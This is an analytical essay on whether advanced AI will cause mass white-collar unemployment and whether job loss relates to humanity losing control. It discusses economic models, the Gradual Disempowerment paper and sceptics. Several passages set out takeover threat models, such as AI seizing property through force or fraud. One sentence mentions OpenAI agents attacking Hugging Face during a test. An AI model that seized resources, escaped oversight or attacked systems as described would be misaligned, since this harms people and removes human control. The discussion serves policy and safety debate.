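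Amodei has since changed his emphasis more than once. In a television interview in November 2025, he said AI would first help junior staff and then replace them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* reports that he found the scale and timing hard to predict. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his view that if exponential progress continued, AI would be better than people "at essentially everything" within a few years.

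By May, Amodei sounded more optimistic. At an event described in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job" and becomes about ten times as productive. He added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might still cause a big disruption. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" but saw "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, perhaps as an intrinsic property of a technology that replicates human cognition so broadly. Anthropic's companion framework, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recommends how governments should respond if unemployment is roughly 5%, if it is 10%, and if it reaches unprecedented levels.

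Critics have attributed both Amodei's warnings about job loss and his recent optimism to commercial motives. When he gave his first warning, they accused him of hyping his product. The Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (iFeng, 2026) relays Business Insider's explanation that the optimism comes as Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to sell shares to the public. Amodei may simply have changed his mind. But if a company can profit from either message, outsiders learn little from its chief executive's choice between them, and they have to judge the argument by the mechanism it proposes for job loss.

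### Automating automation

Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit best known for warning about extinction. In testimony to Canada's parliament, which openparliament.ca reproduces, he set loss of control aside and argued that AGI would still "make all cognitive labour economically redundant". He called this "automating automation". In earlier waves of automation, people had to invent a machine for each kind of work, and displaced workers could move to work that nobody had yet mechanised. A system that could also do the inventing might automate new jobs about as fast as they appeared. Bourgon said the AI companies expected to approach such a system within a few years, though it could take ten if they still needed another advance.

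The argument reached a much larger audience in February 2026 through *Something big is happening in AI*, an essay by Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant. The essay had 65 million views two days after he posted it, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. Shumer (2026) wrote that he was no longer needed for the technical work of his job. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and return to finished software, which the AI had tested by opening it and clicking through it. He expected lawyers, accountants and analysts to have the same experience soon. He argued that displaced factory workers had once been able to retrain for office jobs, but that AI would be improving at whatever office workers retrained for.

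Shumer's account is decent evidence about programming, but programming is an unusually favourable case because an AI can run its own code and see whether it works. It can't test whether a contract protects a client in the same way. Shumer's own job had also changed rather than disappeared. He made Amodei's forecast sound more certain than it was, writing that AI "will" eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs where Amodei had said "could". In a published reply, *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accepted that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed but called Shumer's other conclusions irresponsible.

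Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) make a case for prioritizing job loss that doesn't rely on AGI, so it could justify action now even if AGI were fifty years away. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, they argue that AI safety researchers focus too narrowly on harmful content, manipulation and existential risk, and that the greatest immediate risk may be the loss of "human agency and economic dignity" at work. They fear that companies will automate faster than society can adapt and that the gains will go to owners of capital and highly skilled workers. They recommend supporting displaced workers and paying the people whose work trains AI, along with measures such as watermarking that have little to do with unemployment.

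### How automation can create jobs

Economists respond to this argument by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. Automation takes some of those tasks away from workers. It also makes the product cheaper, so people buy more of it, which creates more work in the tasks that remain. Over time, new tasks appear as well. Employment falls if the first effect outweighs the other two.

Suppose 100 analysts produce 100 reports a week, and AI takes over a share *s* of the tasks at negligible cost. Each analyst now spends all day on the remaining tasks and produces 1/(1 − *s*) reports a week, or 2.5 if *s* = 0.6. If analysts' pay is the only cost and competition forces the price down to match, a report now costs 40% of what it did.

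The next step depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. With a constant elasticity, sales rise to 2.5 to the power *e* times their old level. Dividing by the 2.5 reports that each analyst produces gives the number of analysts:

employment = 100 × (1/(1 − s))^(e − 1)

| Elasticity (e) | Reports sold | Analysts employed |
|---|---|---|
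| 0.5 | 158 | 63 |
| 1 | 250 | 100 |
| 2 | 625 | 250 |

In all three rows, the same AI does the same 60% of the work, but customers spend different amounts on reports. All of that money pays analysts in this example, so after the price falls, employment rises if total spending rises and drops if it drops.

The bottom row is the Jevons paradox, which Amodei invoked in May. William Stanley Jevons noticed in the nineteenth century that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. But demand doesn't always grow this much when work gets cheaper. If AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, the number of lawyers will rise only if demand for legal work grows more than tenfold. A business might commission ten times as much software, but it needs only one set of annual accounts.

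The example doesn't account for the possibility that companies may keep the savings as profit, in which case the price doesn't fall and sales don't rise. The formula also doesn't include time. Lichtenberg points out that customers have to discover new uses for a cheaper service and workers have to retrain, and that cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers immediately, although teller employment fell sharply over two decades.

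### Why AGI could be different

If AI takes over more of the analysts' work and the elasticity stays at 2, the formula gives 1,000 analysts at s = 0.9 and 10,000 at s = 0.99. But at s = 1, analysts have no tasks left to do, so employment is zero however many reports people want.

The figure of 10,000 is unrealistic, because customers would run out of money and uses for reports long before then. But the sudden drop matters, because extra demand creates jobs only where people still do part of the work, and AGI by definition could do most or all of it. An occupation could therefore grow while AI took over 60% or 90% of its tasks and then collapse when AI learned the rest. Rising employment among programmers, for example, would not prove that their jobs were safe.

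This also helps reconcile what Amodei said in May with what he wrote a month later. People can become ten times as productive by concentrating on the last 10% of a job, but only as long as AI can't do that 10%.

New tasks have usually helped workers because people could do them better or more cheaply than the available machines. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* summarises Amodei's argument that AI would be well suited to the new cognitive jobs too. As AI improved from mediocre to excellent work in many fields at once, it might displace people by general cognitive ability rather than by profession, and retraining would then be little help to them.

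Economists can cite comparative advantage as a sound reason to doubt that all paid work would vanish. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour of her time is worth more in court. Similarly, people might keep doing work that AI could do better, as long as computing power was scarce and had more valuable uses. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the remaining work would pay enough to live on. Amodei also suspects that AI will advance too quickly for either comparative advantage or the Jevons paradox to protect workers.

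### What might keep people employed

The best economic reply is that AI will continue to leave some work for people. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, made this case in July 2026. He called AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged", meaning it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. Lichtenberg reports that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US government's catalogue, and that complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes. McCrory saw no material effect on US unemployment and didn't expect a noticeable one within a year.

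McCrory's evidence concerns systems that people have already used, so it is a good reason to reject forecasts of more rapid displacement but a weaker reason to dismiss AGI. He conceded that standard economic models would allow far more drastic change if AI began to automate innovation.

A second reply is that customers will want people even when machines are better. Hazra and colleagues note that AI fails to replace the empathy of a good nurse, and Amodei points out that people still admire chess champions who would lose to a computer. If AI made most goods very cheap, people might well spend more of their money on human company and care. But this would help nurses more than analysts, because few people care who prepared a spreadsheet. Admiration for chess champions also supports few jobs, since only a handful of players make a living from the game.

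Others expect adoption to be slow, because companies are disorganised, regulators are cautious and the law often requires a person to take responsibility. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a reply to the writer David Oks, accepts part of this but argues that such friction protects workers only temporarily. Companies that want to cut costs will eventually find the routine jobs that survive through inertia, and new firms may never create such jobs.

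Delaying automation would still help workers. If extra demand and retraining take ten years to create new jobs, automation that takes fifteen years will do much less harm than automation that takes three. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary quoted by Semafor, expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys but still worries about the transition. The disagreement over speed may therefore matter more to people now in mid-career than the disagreement over the long-run effect on the economy.

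### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) quantifies these effects for the US economy. McCrory is a co-author, and the Anthropic Institute published the paper. In the model, work consists of tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and AI does some tasks and helps people with others. The tasks complement one another, so cheap AI work raises the value of work that only people can do. Displaced office workers take time to find jobs elsewhere.

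The growth figures below come from the paper, and the others from The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026).

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Unemployment among knowledge workers | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 4.5% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | 17.9% | 45.2% |

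In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that in this scenario overall unemployment reaches nearly 12% and white-collar employment falls by more than 20%. The second figure is larger because some of the people who leave office work find other jobs. This is the only one of the three scenarios in which unemployment reaches even the lower end of Amodei's range.

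Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the 17.9% figure is not a forecast. The model may understate the harm because it assumes that displaced workers who change occupation immediately earn the going wage there, and that unemployed people's reduced spending never costs anyone else a job. It also omits some of the ways AI research could speed up further automation. Even the extreme scenario falls well short of AGI, since people still do more than half of the cognitive work. Nearly all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, so a calm labour market in 2026 is compatible with any of them.

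### Why office workers first

Economists define an occupation's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure alone doesn't predict job loss, but it indicates which occupations AI could affect. Office workers are highly exposed because they already receive and deliver their work by computer. Once a company has a system that can do such work, running another copy is cheap. Replacing a warehouse worker or a plumber also requires building, delivering and maintaining a robot.

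Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, made this distinction in an interview with Palisade Research. According to Kiến Thức's *Nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic cảnh báo AI có thể xóa sổ việc làm*, a Vietnamese news report, he thought AI might match or surpass leading experts in most fields around the end of 2027. He expected manufacturing, transport and in-person services to take longer because they need robots, automated factories and a lot of capital. He thought almost everyone might be unable to find work in the long run. Drago also expects AGI to reach white-collar workplaces first and blue-collar ones soon after, as robotics improves.

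In the meantime, manual workers could benefit. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, wages outside cognitive occupations end up 34% higher than they would have been without AI, while cognitive wages end up 11.5% lower. Office workers could learn a trade, but a software engineer would need time to become an electrician. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie think tank, told ChinaTalk that he doubted whether plumbing, nursing, teaching and electrical work could absorb enough people. The higher wages also depend on the model's assumption that robotics won't advance rapidly, which is largely why the projections stop at 2030.

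### Who trains the next seniors?

Most forecasters expect junior office staff to suffer first. Aneesh Raman of LinkedIn warned in 2025 that AI was breaking "the bottom rungs of the career ladder", such as the document review that teaches young lawyers their trade. Leicht explained to ChinaTalk why this could hurt employers as well as graduates. Junior staff do a lot of repetitive work that AI agents are good at, and firms hire junior staff partly as an investment, because they become useful after a few years. Each firm can save money by using agents and hoping that another firm will do the training. If every firm does this, the economy runs short of people with five to eight years' experience, whom it needs to supervise the agents.

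Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Say a firm pays a junior employee $60,000 a year for work worth $55,000, so three years of training cost it $15,000. Once trained, the worker is worth $50,000 more than their pay to whoever employs them, but half of trainees leave for a rival. The firm hires because it expects to get back $25,000 per trainee, which is more than the training cost.

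Then AI takes over some of the junior work, and the value of a trainee's work falls to $48,000 a year. Training now costs the firm $36,000, but it still expects only $25,000 back, so it stops hiring trainees. The economy loses a $50,000 gain that would have cost $36,000.

Trainees could solve part of this problem by accepting lower pay, as apprentices do. Leicht tentatively favours subsidising junior hiring, which he calls the least bad option. But he worries that a subsidy could preserve a kind of junior job that no longer makes sense and keep firms and universities from finding a better way to train people.

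The pipeline argument also holds only if employers will still need experienced people. If AI overtakes senior staff before today's graduates would have become senior, those graduates will still have lost their careers, but employers won't need them in senior roles. The argument is therefore a better reason to prepare for AI that stalls at the level of a good junior employee than for AGI. Someone who expects AGI within five years should worry much more about how graduates will earn a living than about a shortage of managers in 2034.

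## The argument that job loss and loss of control are one problem

Some writers think that mass job loss and the loss of human control over the future are a single problem, because graduates who can't find work lose an income and may also lose some of their power. Employers give in to strikes because they need workers, and governments build schools partly because they need people who can work and pay taxes. If AI did the work, employers and governments would have less reason to treat people well.

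Grace makes the boldest version of this claim, that unemployment is only the most visible part of a wider loss. If people lost only their wages, she writes, the upheaval would be excruciating but probably wouldn't lead to extinction. She finds it implausible, however, that people could be unemployable and still do well at political strategy. She says that asking whether someone fears unemployment or extinction more is like asking whether they wear a seatbelt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

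Grace gives a good reason to think that job loss and loss of control could have the same cause: AI more capable than people. But problems with the same cause can still need different solutions. A drought can ruin a harvest and start forest fires, but irrigating the fields does nothing about the fires. Grace accepts that either disaster could happen without the other. AI that cared about people in the right way could take every job and leave everyone well off, and an extremely capable system could kill everyone while they were still employed. Protecting jobs would help humanity keep control only if job loss itself weakened that control.

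### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity would lose its influence step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaced people in the economy, politics and culture. According to the paper, this gradual disempowerment would not require any AI to plot against anyone. It would be the combined effect of managers, officials and customers each making choices that suit them. A version of the paper, *Position* (2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a format for arguments more than for experimental results.

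Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. The paper gives more weight to the less visible fact that these institutions can't run without human work. A town has coffee for sale because people there have money to spend, and they have money because someone needs their labour. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and pay for labour about 60%, so human wants and human work drive most of the economy.

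Governments also need taxpayers, soldiers, police and clerks. The political scientist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that this dependence pushed states to become more inclusive. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey him. Human guards sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours, but AI guards might never refuse.

The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from rentier states, which live on oil revenue or other income instead of taxes on their citizens. Their governments can be less responsive to the public, and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The comparison with AI is suggestive but loose. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so AI could make a government far less dependent on its citizens than oil does. Norway, however, grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong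 institutions. A country might therefore do much better if it secured people's rights before their labour lost its value.

The argument about culture is similar but more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so an ideology that killed its followers tended to die with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology in circulation without any followers. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023, as an early example of culture spreading partly through machines. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so the example shows that the process is possible but not that it is dangerous.

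### From lost jobs to lost control

Competition is the main reason to expect people to go along with their own replacement. A company that has a person check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow minimum wage and safety rules for human workers, and few of these requirements have an equivalent for AI. Once students and employers expect AI to master a skill, they have less reason to invest in learning or teaching it, so people get worse at the work and become easier to replace. Governments face similar pressure from rival states that let AI run their armies and administrations.

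Kulveit and colleagues think governments could fail to protect people from the economy at the same time as voters lose the ability to restrain governments. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Even a successful remedy can shift the problem from the economy to politics. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income, it prevents poverty, but the government then depends on the companies for money and the public depends on the government. Citizens can no longer bargain by withholding their labour, which leaves them with little leverage except their votes.

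The process could be pleasant for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people may keep getting richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones, much as the analysts' employment does in the task model. If this happened, people would have the least reason to object during the period when their objections could have the most effect.

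In absolute disempowerment, the extreme case, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that produces more than ever. Businesses run by AI might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains for necessities if human customers had too little money to make them profitable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a shorter version of this path, in which widespread use of AI displaces workers from economically viable jobs and they can't afford to survive. On this account, safety work on the AI itself would provide only some of the protection needed, and much would have to come later, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

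Kulveit and colleagues say only that extinction is plausible. In 2024, Andrew Critch, a researcher they quote, estimated a 50% chance, on top of the risk from other dangers, that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction. He put most of this probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying in the following decade. This is a personal estimate, and few of the arguments above include dates.

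The early steps of the argument are much better supported than the last ones. Governments and employers seem to treat people worse when they need them less. But this is weak evidence that everyone would die, because some people would still own the AI companies or hold office, and they would want to stay alive.

### Collapse without a takeover

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another gradual route to disaster in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts two hypotheses. In the "decisive" one, superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the "accumulative" one, smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening society until a fairly modest shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to how individually minor greenhouse gas emissions add up to climate change.

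Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new jobs never appeared in large numbers because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, and hardly anyone trusts them. The 40% figure is part of the thought experiment, not a forecast. Unemployment contributes to the danger, but a country with the same unemployment might well cope if it had a reliable power supply and a trusted government.

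Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a crash, whereas the economy might boom throughout the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Shocks that do more damage each time and take longer to recover from would be warning signs of Kasirzadeh's scenario, but anyone watching for gradual disempowerment would have to be suspicious of good economic news.

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise a philosophical model of how humanity might survive AI. Vredenburgh suspects that many people in AI safety think too narrowly about how an existential threat could arise, and thinks that a model covering more mechanisms would have to be more complicated. The criticism applies to anyone who assumes that preventing a takeover would make us safe.

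A more modest way to connect the two worries is to call job loss an existential risk factor, meaning something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, or makes us less able to respond to one, without being one itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives the example of a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could lead the countries involved to develop or use more dangerous weapons. The paper argues that AI well short of AGI can also be a risk factor, for instance by contributing to an arms race between states.

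Mass unemployment would fit the definition if, for example, impoverished voters elected a government that scrapped safety rules to catch up with a rival. This claim is much easier to defend than Grace's, because it only requires job loss to make a catastrophe somewhat more likely. But it gives a weaker reason to prioritise jobs. Many other things are risk factors, and a government would have to ask whether reducing unemployment was a cheaper way to lower the risk than, say, negotiating with the rival.

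### Which jobs keep people in control

If the danger is a loss of power, some jobs matter far more than others. jesswhittles asks whether people should avoid automating some kinds of work so that humanity as a whole keeps important types of power, and suggests looking at parts of politics, the economy and infrastructure. Somebody worried only about incomes would have little reason to single out particular jobs, since an unemployed accountant needs money as much as an unemployed judge does. A country could probably automate most of its accounting and lose little control over its future, but if it replaced its soldiers, judges and tax officials, it would lose the people who can refuse an improper order.

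She makes a similar point about universal basic income. It would give people without jobs the money they need, but it leaves open how they would have any power. She would like to see political and economic models that tie power less closely to work, but admits she doesn't really know how to think about what those would be. Some people already have this problem, such as those who can't use modern technology or are too unwell to work. She suggests that groups concerned about them could ally with people who worry about humanity losing power to machines.

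Reserving jobs for people could be expensive. Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight and limits on AI owning assets as possible measures, but they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs, the harder companies will try to get around it, and countries that keep the rule may fall behind countries that don't. Requiring human judges would also protect nobody if they signed whatever the AI drafted, so the law would have to preserve their real discretion, which is harder to specify than the number of judges.

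### Trade at 50 cents an hour

Some of the people who worry most about extinction don't accept that it has much to do with unemployment. They start from comparative advantage, the reason a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him. For the same reason, people could still have work even if AI outperformed them at every task.

Even if people can still find work, it may not pay enough to live on. Suppose a person works eight hours a day and needs $24 a day to live, and AI can do an hour of their work for $0.50. An employer might still hire the person for $0.50 an hour or less, so trade remains possible. But at $0.50 an hour, the person earns $4 in an eight-hour day and would have to work 48 hours a day to earn $24.

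This example assumes that the person works as fast as the AI. More generally, let *c* be the cost of running the AI for an hour, and let *r* be the person's hourly output divided by the AI's. If the two do equally good work, the most that an employer would pay is

highest hourly wage = c × r

Under comparative advantage, the person does the task for which *r* is highest. If AI is better at everything, *r* is below 1 even for that task, so the wage is below *c*. When AI costs $0.50 an hour, a person could earn $3 an hour only by being six times as productive as the AI.

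People could earn more if scarce computing power made AI expensive. If an hour of AI cost $6, a person who was 60% as productive could earn $3.60. But companies can build more chips and data centres, and competition between them would push the price down towards the cost of running the machines. AI might also make food and housing so cheap that a person could live on $0.40 an hour, or it might raise the cost of living by increasing demand for land and energy.

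People can also live without wages, as most pensioners do. The person in the example earns $4 a day and needs another $20 a day, or $7,300 a year, which savings of $146,000 earning 5% would cover. Someone who owned a little land could farm it with cheap machines and might live better than before. As long as AI respects people's property, it can push wages close to zero without making humanity as a whole any poorer.

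The critics conclude that AI could ruin all of humanity only by taking people's property through force or fraud. A very capable AI with its own aims might do that, since people own nearly everything it could use and some wouldn't sell. But this would be conquest, and it could happen before many people had lost their jobs. The critics therefore think studying unemployment is a poor way to understand the danger.

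### Who owns the property and who guards it

This is sound economics, but most people don't have $146,000. The poorer half of the world's adults own only a percent or two of its wealth, so they would need help. Giving $7,300 a year to 100 million people would cost $730 billion, or about 2.5% of what the US economy now produces. A rich country could easily afford this, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will become less willing to pay once they no longer need the recipients.

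Owners aren't necessarily safe either, because they depend on others to enforce their property rights. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whose 2018 work Kulveit and colleagues summarise, considered a future in which fast-multiplying AI makes necessities unaffordable and leaves people too weak to defend their property. If the police and courts run on AI, a person's savings are safe only as long as that AI recognises the owner's claim.

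Theft would also do more damage than it does today. In the exchange that followed *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed critique of the paper, one of the paper's defenders pointed out that people who lose their savings won't starve if they can still work, but pensioners who lose their pensions might.

Another worry is that ordinary people may not be allowed to buy the assets that grow fastest. The same defender noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Ordinary savers could therefore fall behind the people who can invest, but this doesn't show that AI would overtake them, since the law keeps most AI systems out of such investments too.

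If those people kept their property and nobody else received any help, 99% of humanity could be ruined. The critics are right that this would be terrible but would not be extinction, since a few thousand families with farms and robots could keep the species going indefinitely. Whether it would count as an existential catastrophe depends on whether "the permanent loss of humanity's power over its future" includes a case where most humans lose that power but some keep it.

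The distinction may not comfort someone in the 99%, but it affects what we should do. We need AI that doesn't turn on its owners to prevent extinction. Preventing rule by a few owners requires spreading ownership and political power more widely, and perfectly obedient AI could make that harder.

### Would the people at the top lose power too?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique, argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding nearly all the power. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition between copies may push their pay down to the cost of their computing power, and governments could tax whatever is left.

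The critic also doubts that political leaders and the heads of AI companies would let themselves lose control, because there are few of them and a truthful AI would warn them. The critic roughly estimates that a future where alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

One of the paper's authors replied that people can own something in name without controlling it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has little say over how much it collects or what happens to the money. A commenter objected that kings lost their power partly through violence. Charles I was executed after he tried to overrule Parliament, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered his fate. On this reading, the monarchy's decline looks more like the violent takeover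 that the paper contrasts with its own scenario.

The landed aristocracy is a better precedent for Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They cite Beren Millidge's observation that English landowners began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Nobody had to confiscate their estates, because the new wealth came from elsewhere. But the landowners' descendants didn't starve, so the example supports relative disempowerment and gives little support to absolute disempowerment.

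A defender of the paper also argued that leaders might see the danger and accept it anyway. Someone might agree to let AI take over in a century in exchange for wealth and power until then, and rivals might have to make similar bargains to keep up. Companies might also reject safe AI if it were much less useful than unsafe AI. The critic would call much of this misalignment, so the two partly disagree about whether AI is "aligned" when it does what its developer wants, or only when it also serves people's long-term interests.

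The critic then tried to build the strongest version of the story. In it, customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling AI that warns them, and people adopt ideologies that justify handing over control. The critic found this more convincing than expected, but still thought such a large change was unlikely.

The critic also suggests leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until later, because people will understand the problem better as it unfolds and will have AI to help them respond. A coup or a sudden takeover might leave no time for that. This is a reasonable argument about research, but waiting is riskier for political reforms. If people lose leverage as they lose jobs, they can win new rights more easily while employers and governments still need them.

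In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh from a sociological standpoint. He argues that in their scenarios technology drives events, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and every feedback loop makes the danger worse. He draws on the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

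Jedlička points out that people react to what they believe is happening. For example, customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He therefore expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity".

Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice that they were losing control and organise to stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. But that doesn't explain why the companies would win. Job loss is easy to notice, and many people would probably object to it while most of them still had jobs and votes. Their resistance makes complete disempowerment less likely, though it could also bring turmoil that leaves people worse off.

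### What would settle the dispute

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. They give no figures, and the share would be awkward to measure. If a lawyer uses AI to draft a contract and then corrects it, someone has to decide how much of the fee to credit to the lawyer and how much to the AI.

Even a perfect measure of AI's share of output wouldn't settle the dispute, because the same share can leave people with very different amounts of power. AI might produce 60% of output in each of two countries. In the first, the profits go to pension funds and voters still throw out governments they dislike. In the second, the profits go to a few families and elections change nothing, so most people have lost nearly all their power.

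Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, how complex laws become and how well democratic processes still work. Researchers would have to look for changes over time, because people's control is already far from complete. For example, a majority that wanted to shut down a particular data centre might not succeed today.

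The competing views do predict different things:

| What happens as AI does more of the work | Which view it would support |
|---|---|
| Living standards and voters' influence hold up | Job loss and loss of control are separate problems |
| A few owners get most of the income and stay firmly in charge | The main danger is concentration of power |
| Governments neglect citizens as they rely less on taxing wages | Job loss itself weakens people's control |
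| Even owners and officials can't reverse what AI systems decide | Gradual disempowerment could reach everyone |
| AI systems seize resources while most people still have jobs | The main danger is conquest |

Researchers could get some evidence sooner from history, by studying whether governments became less responsive when they began to get less of their revenue from taxing wages, and whether strong institutions prevented this. Nobody can test the prediction of conquest in the same way. AI doesn't need a large share of the economy to seize property by force, so a low share of GDP shouldn't reassure anyone who expects it to do so.

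## The argument that both worries mislead

Most people in these disputes agree that AI will transform society but disagree about how. A third group doubts that it will do so soon, or distrusts the people who predict it. These sceptics think that a government guided by forecasts of extinction or mass unemployment would prepare for the wrong things. Some add that the forecasts are a form of advertising, and others that they distract from harms AI already causes. These claims are independent, so the evidence may support some better than others.

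### An ordinary technology

The best-known version of the first claim appears in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies because both changed most of economic life over decades while people stayed in charge of them.

The essay separates inventing an AI method from building useful products and from organisations adopting them. Research can advance quickly while budgets, training and liability law slow adoption. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when they redesigned whole factories around many small motors. Similarly, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system has to check it on its own patients, connect it to its records and settle who is responsible for mistakes. A more capable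 model would do little to speed this up. If most important work is like this, office workers will have time to adjust.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a clever system can do little unless people give it money, access or machinery, and that organisations have good reasons to withhold these from software they don't trust. They therefore recommend making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, for example by improving computer security. They are wary of restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those developers failed.

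This is a good argument against forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, though office software needs no new wiring and can spread faster than electric motors did. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because a system can be dangerous without being widely adopted. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and no customer had reorganised anything around them. Slow adoption would limit how much a rogue system could reach, but it wouldn't prevent such an attack.

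The comparison with electricity is also compatible with large job losses, since ordinary technology has eliminated most of the jobs in some occupations before. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. The view is therefore mainly about how quickly AI will have its effects, and it leaves open how large they will eventually be.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept a further limit to their argument. In November 2025 they published a statement of common ground with several *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. The history of electricity is therefore a poor guide to what to do if AGI comes soon. The two sides differ mostly over how likely that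 is and how much to spend preparing for it.

### Fear as advertising

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. He complains that when Coxon and Hubinger gave their warnings in September 2026, journalists assumed that the people who build the technology know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In his view, anyone arguing over whether the risk is 1% or 10% has already accepted the industry's picture of brilliant men building machines beyond everyone else's understanding.

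Other sceptics point to the labs' commercial interests. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an explainer from the news agency AFP, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI will probably sell shares to the public soon, and that frightening warnings can make AI look powerful and worth investing in. In Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and says he thinks the labs find them tempting because they help with recruiting.

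The charge that these warnings help sell AI fits forecasts of job loss better than forecasts of extinction. An employer who hears that AI can do an analyst's work has a reason to buy it. Warnings of extinction can only help sales indirectly, because hardly anyone buys a product for its potential to kill them.

If the warnings were mainly advertising, we would expect alarm to be good for business, and we would expect companies to avoid precautions that cost them money. We would also expect people with nothing to sell to be much less worried.

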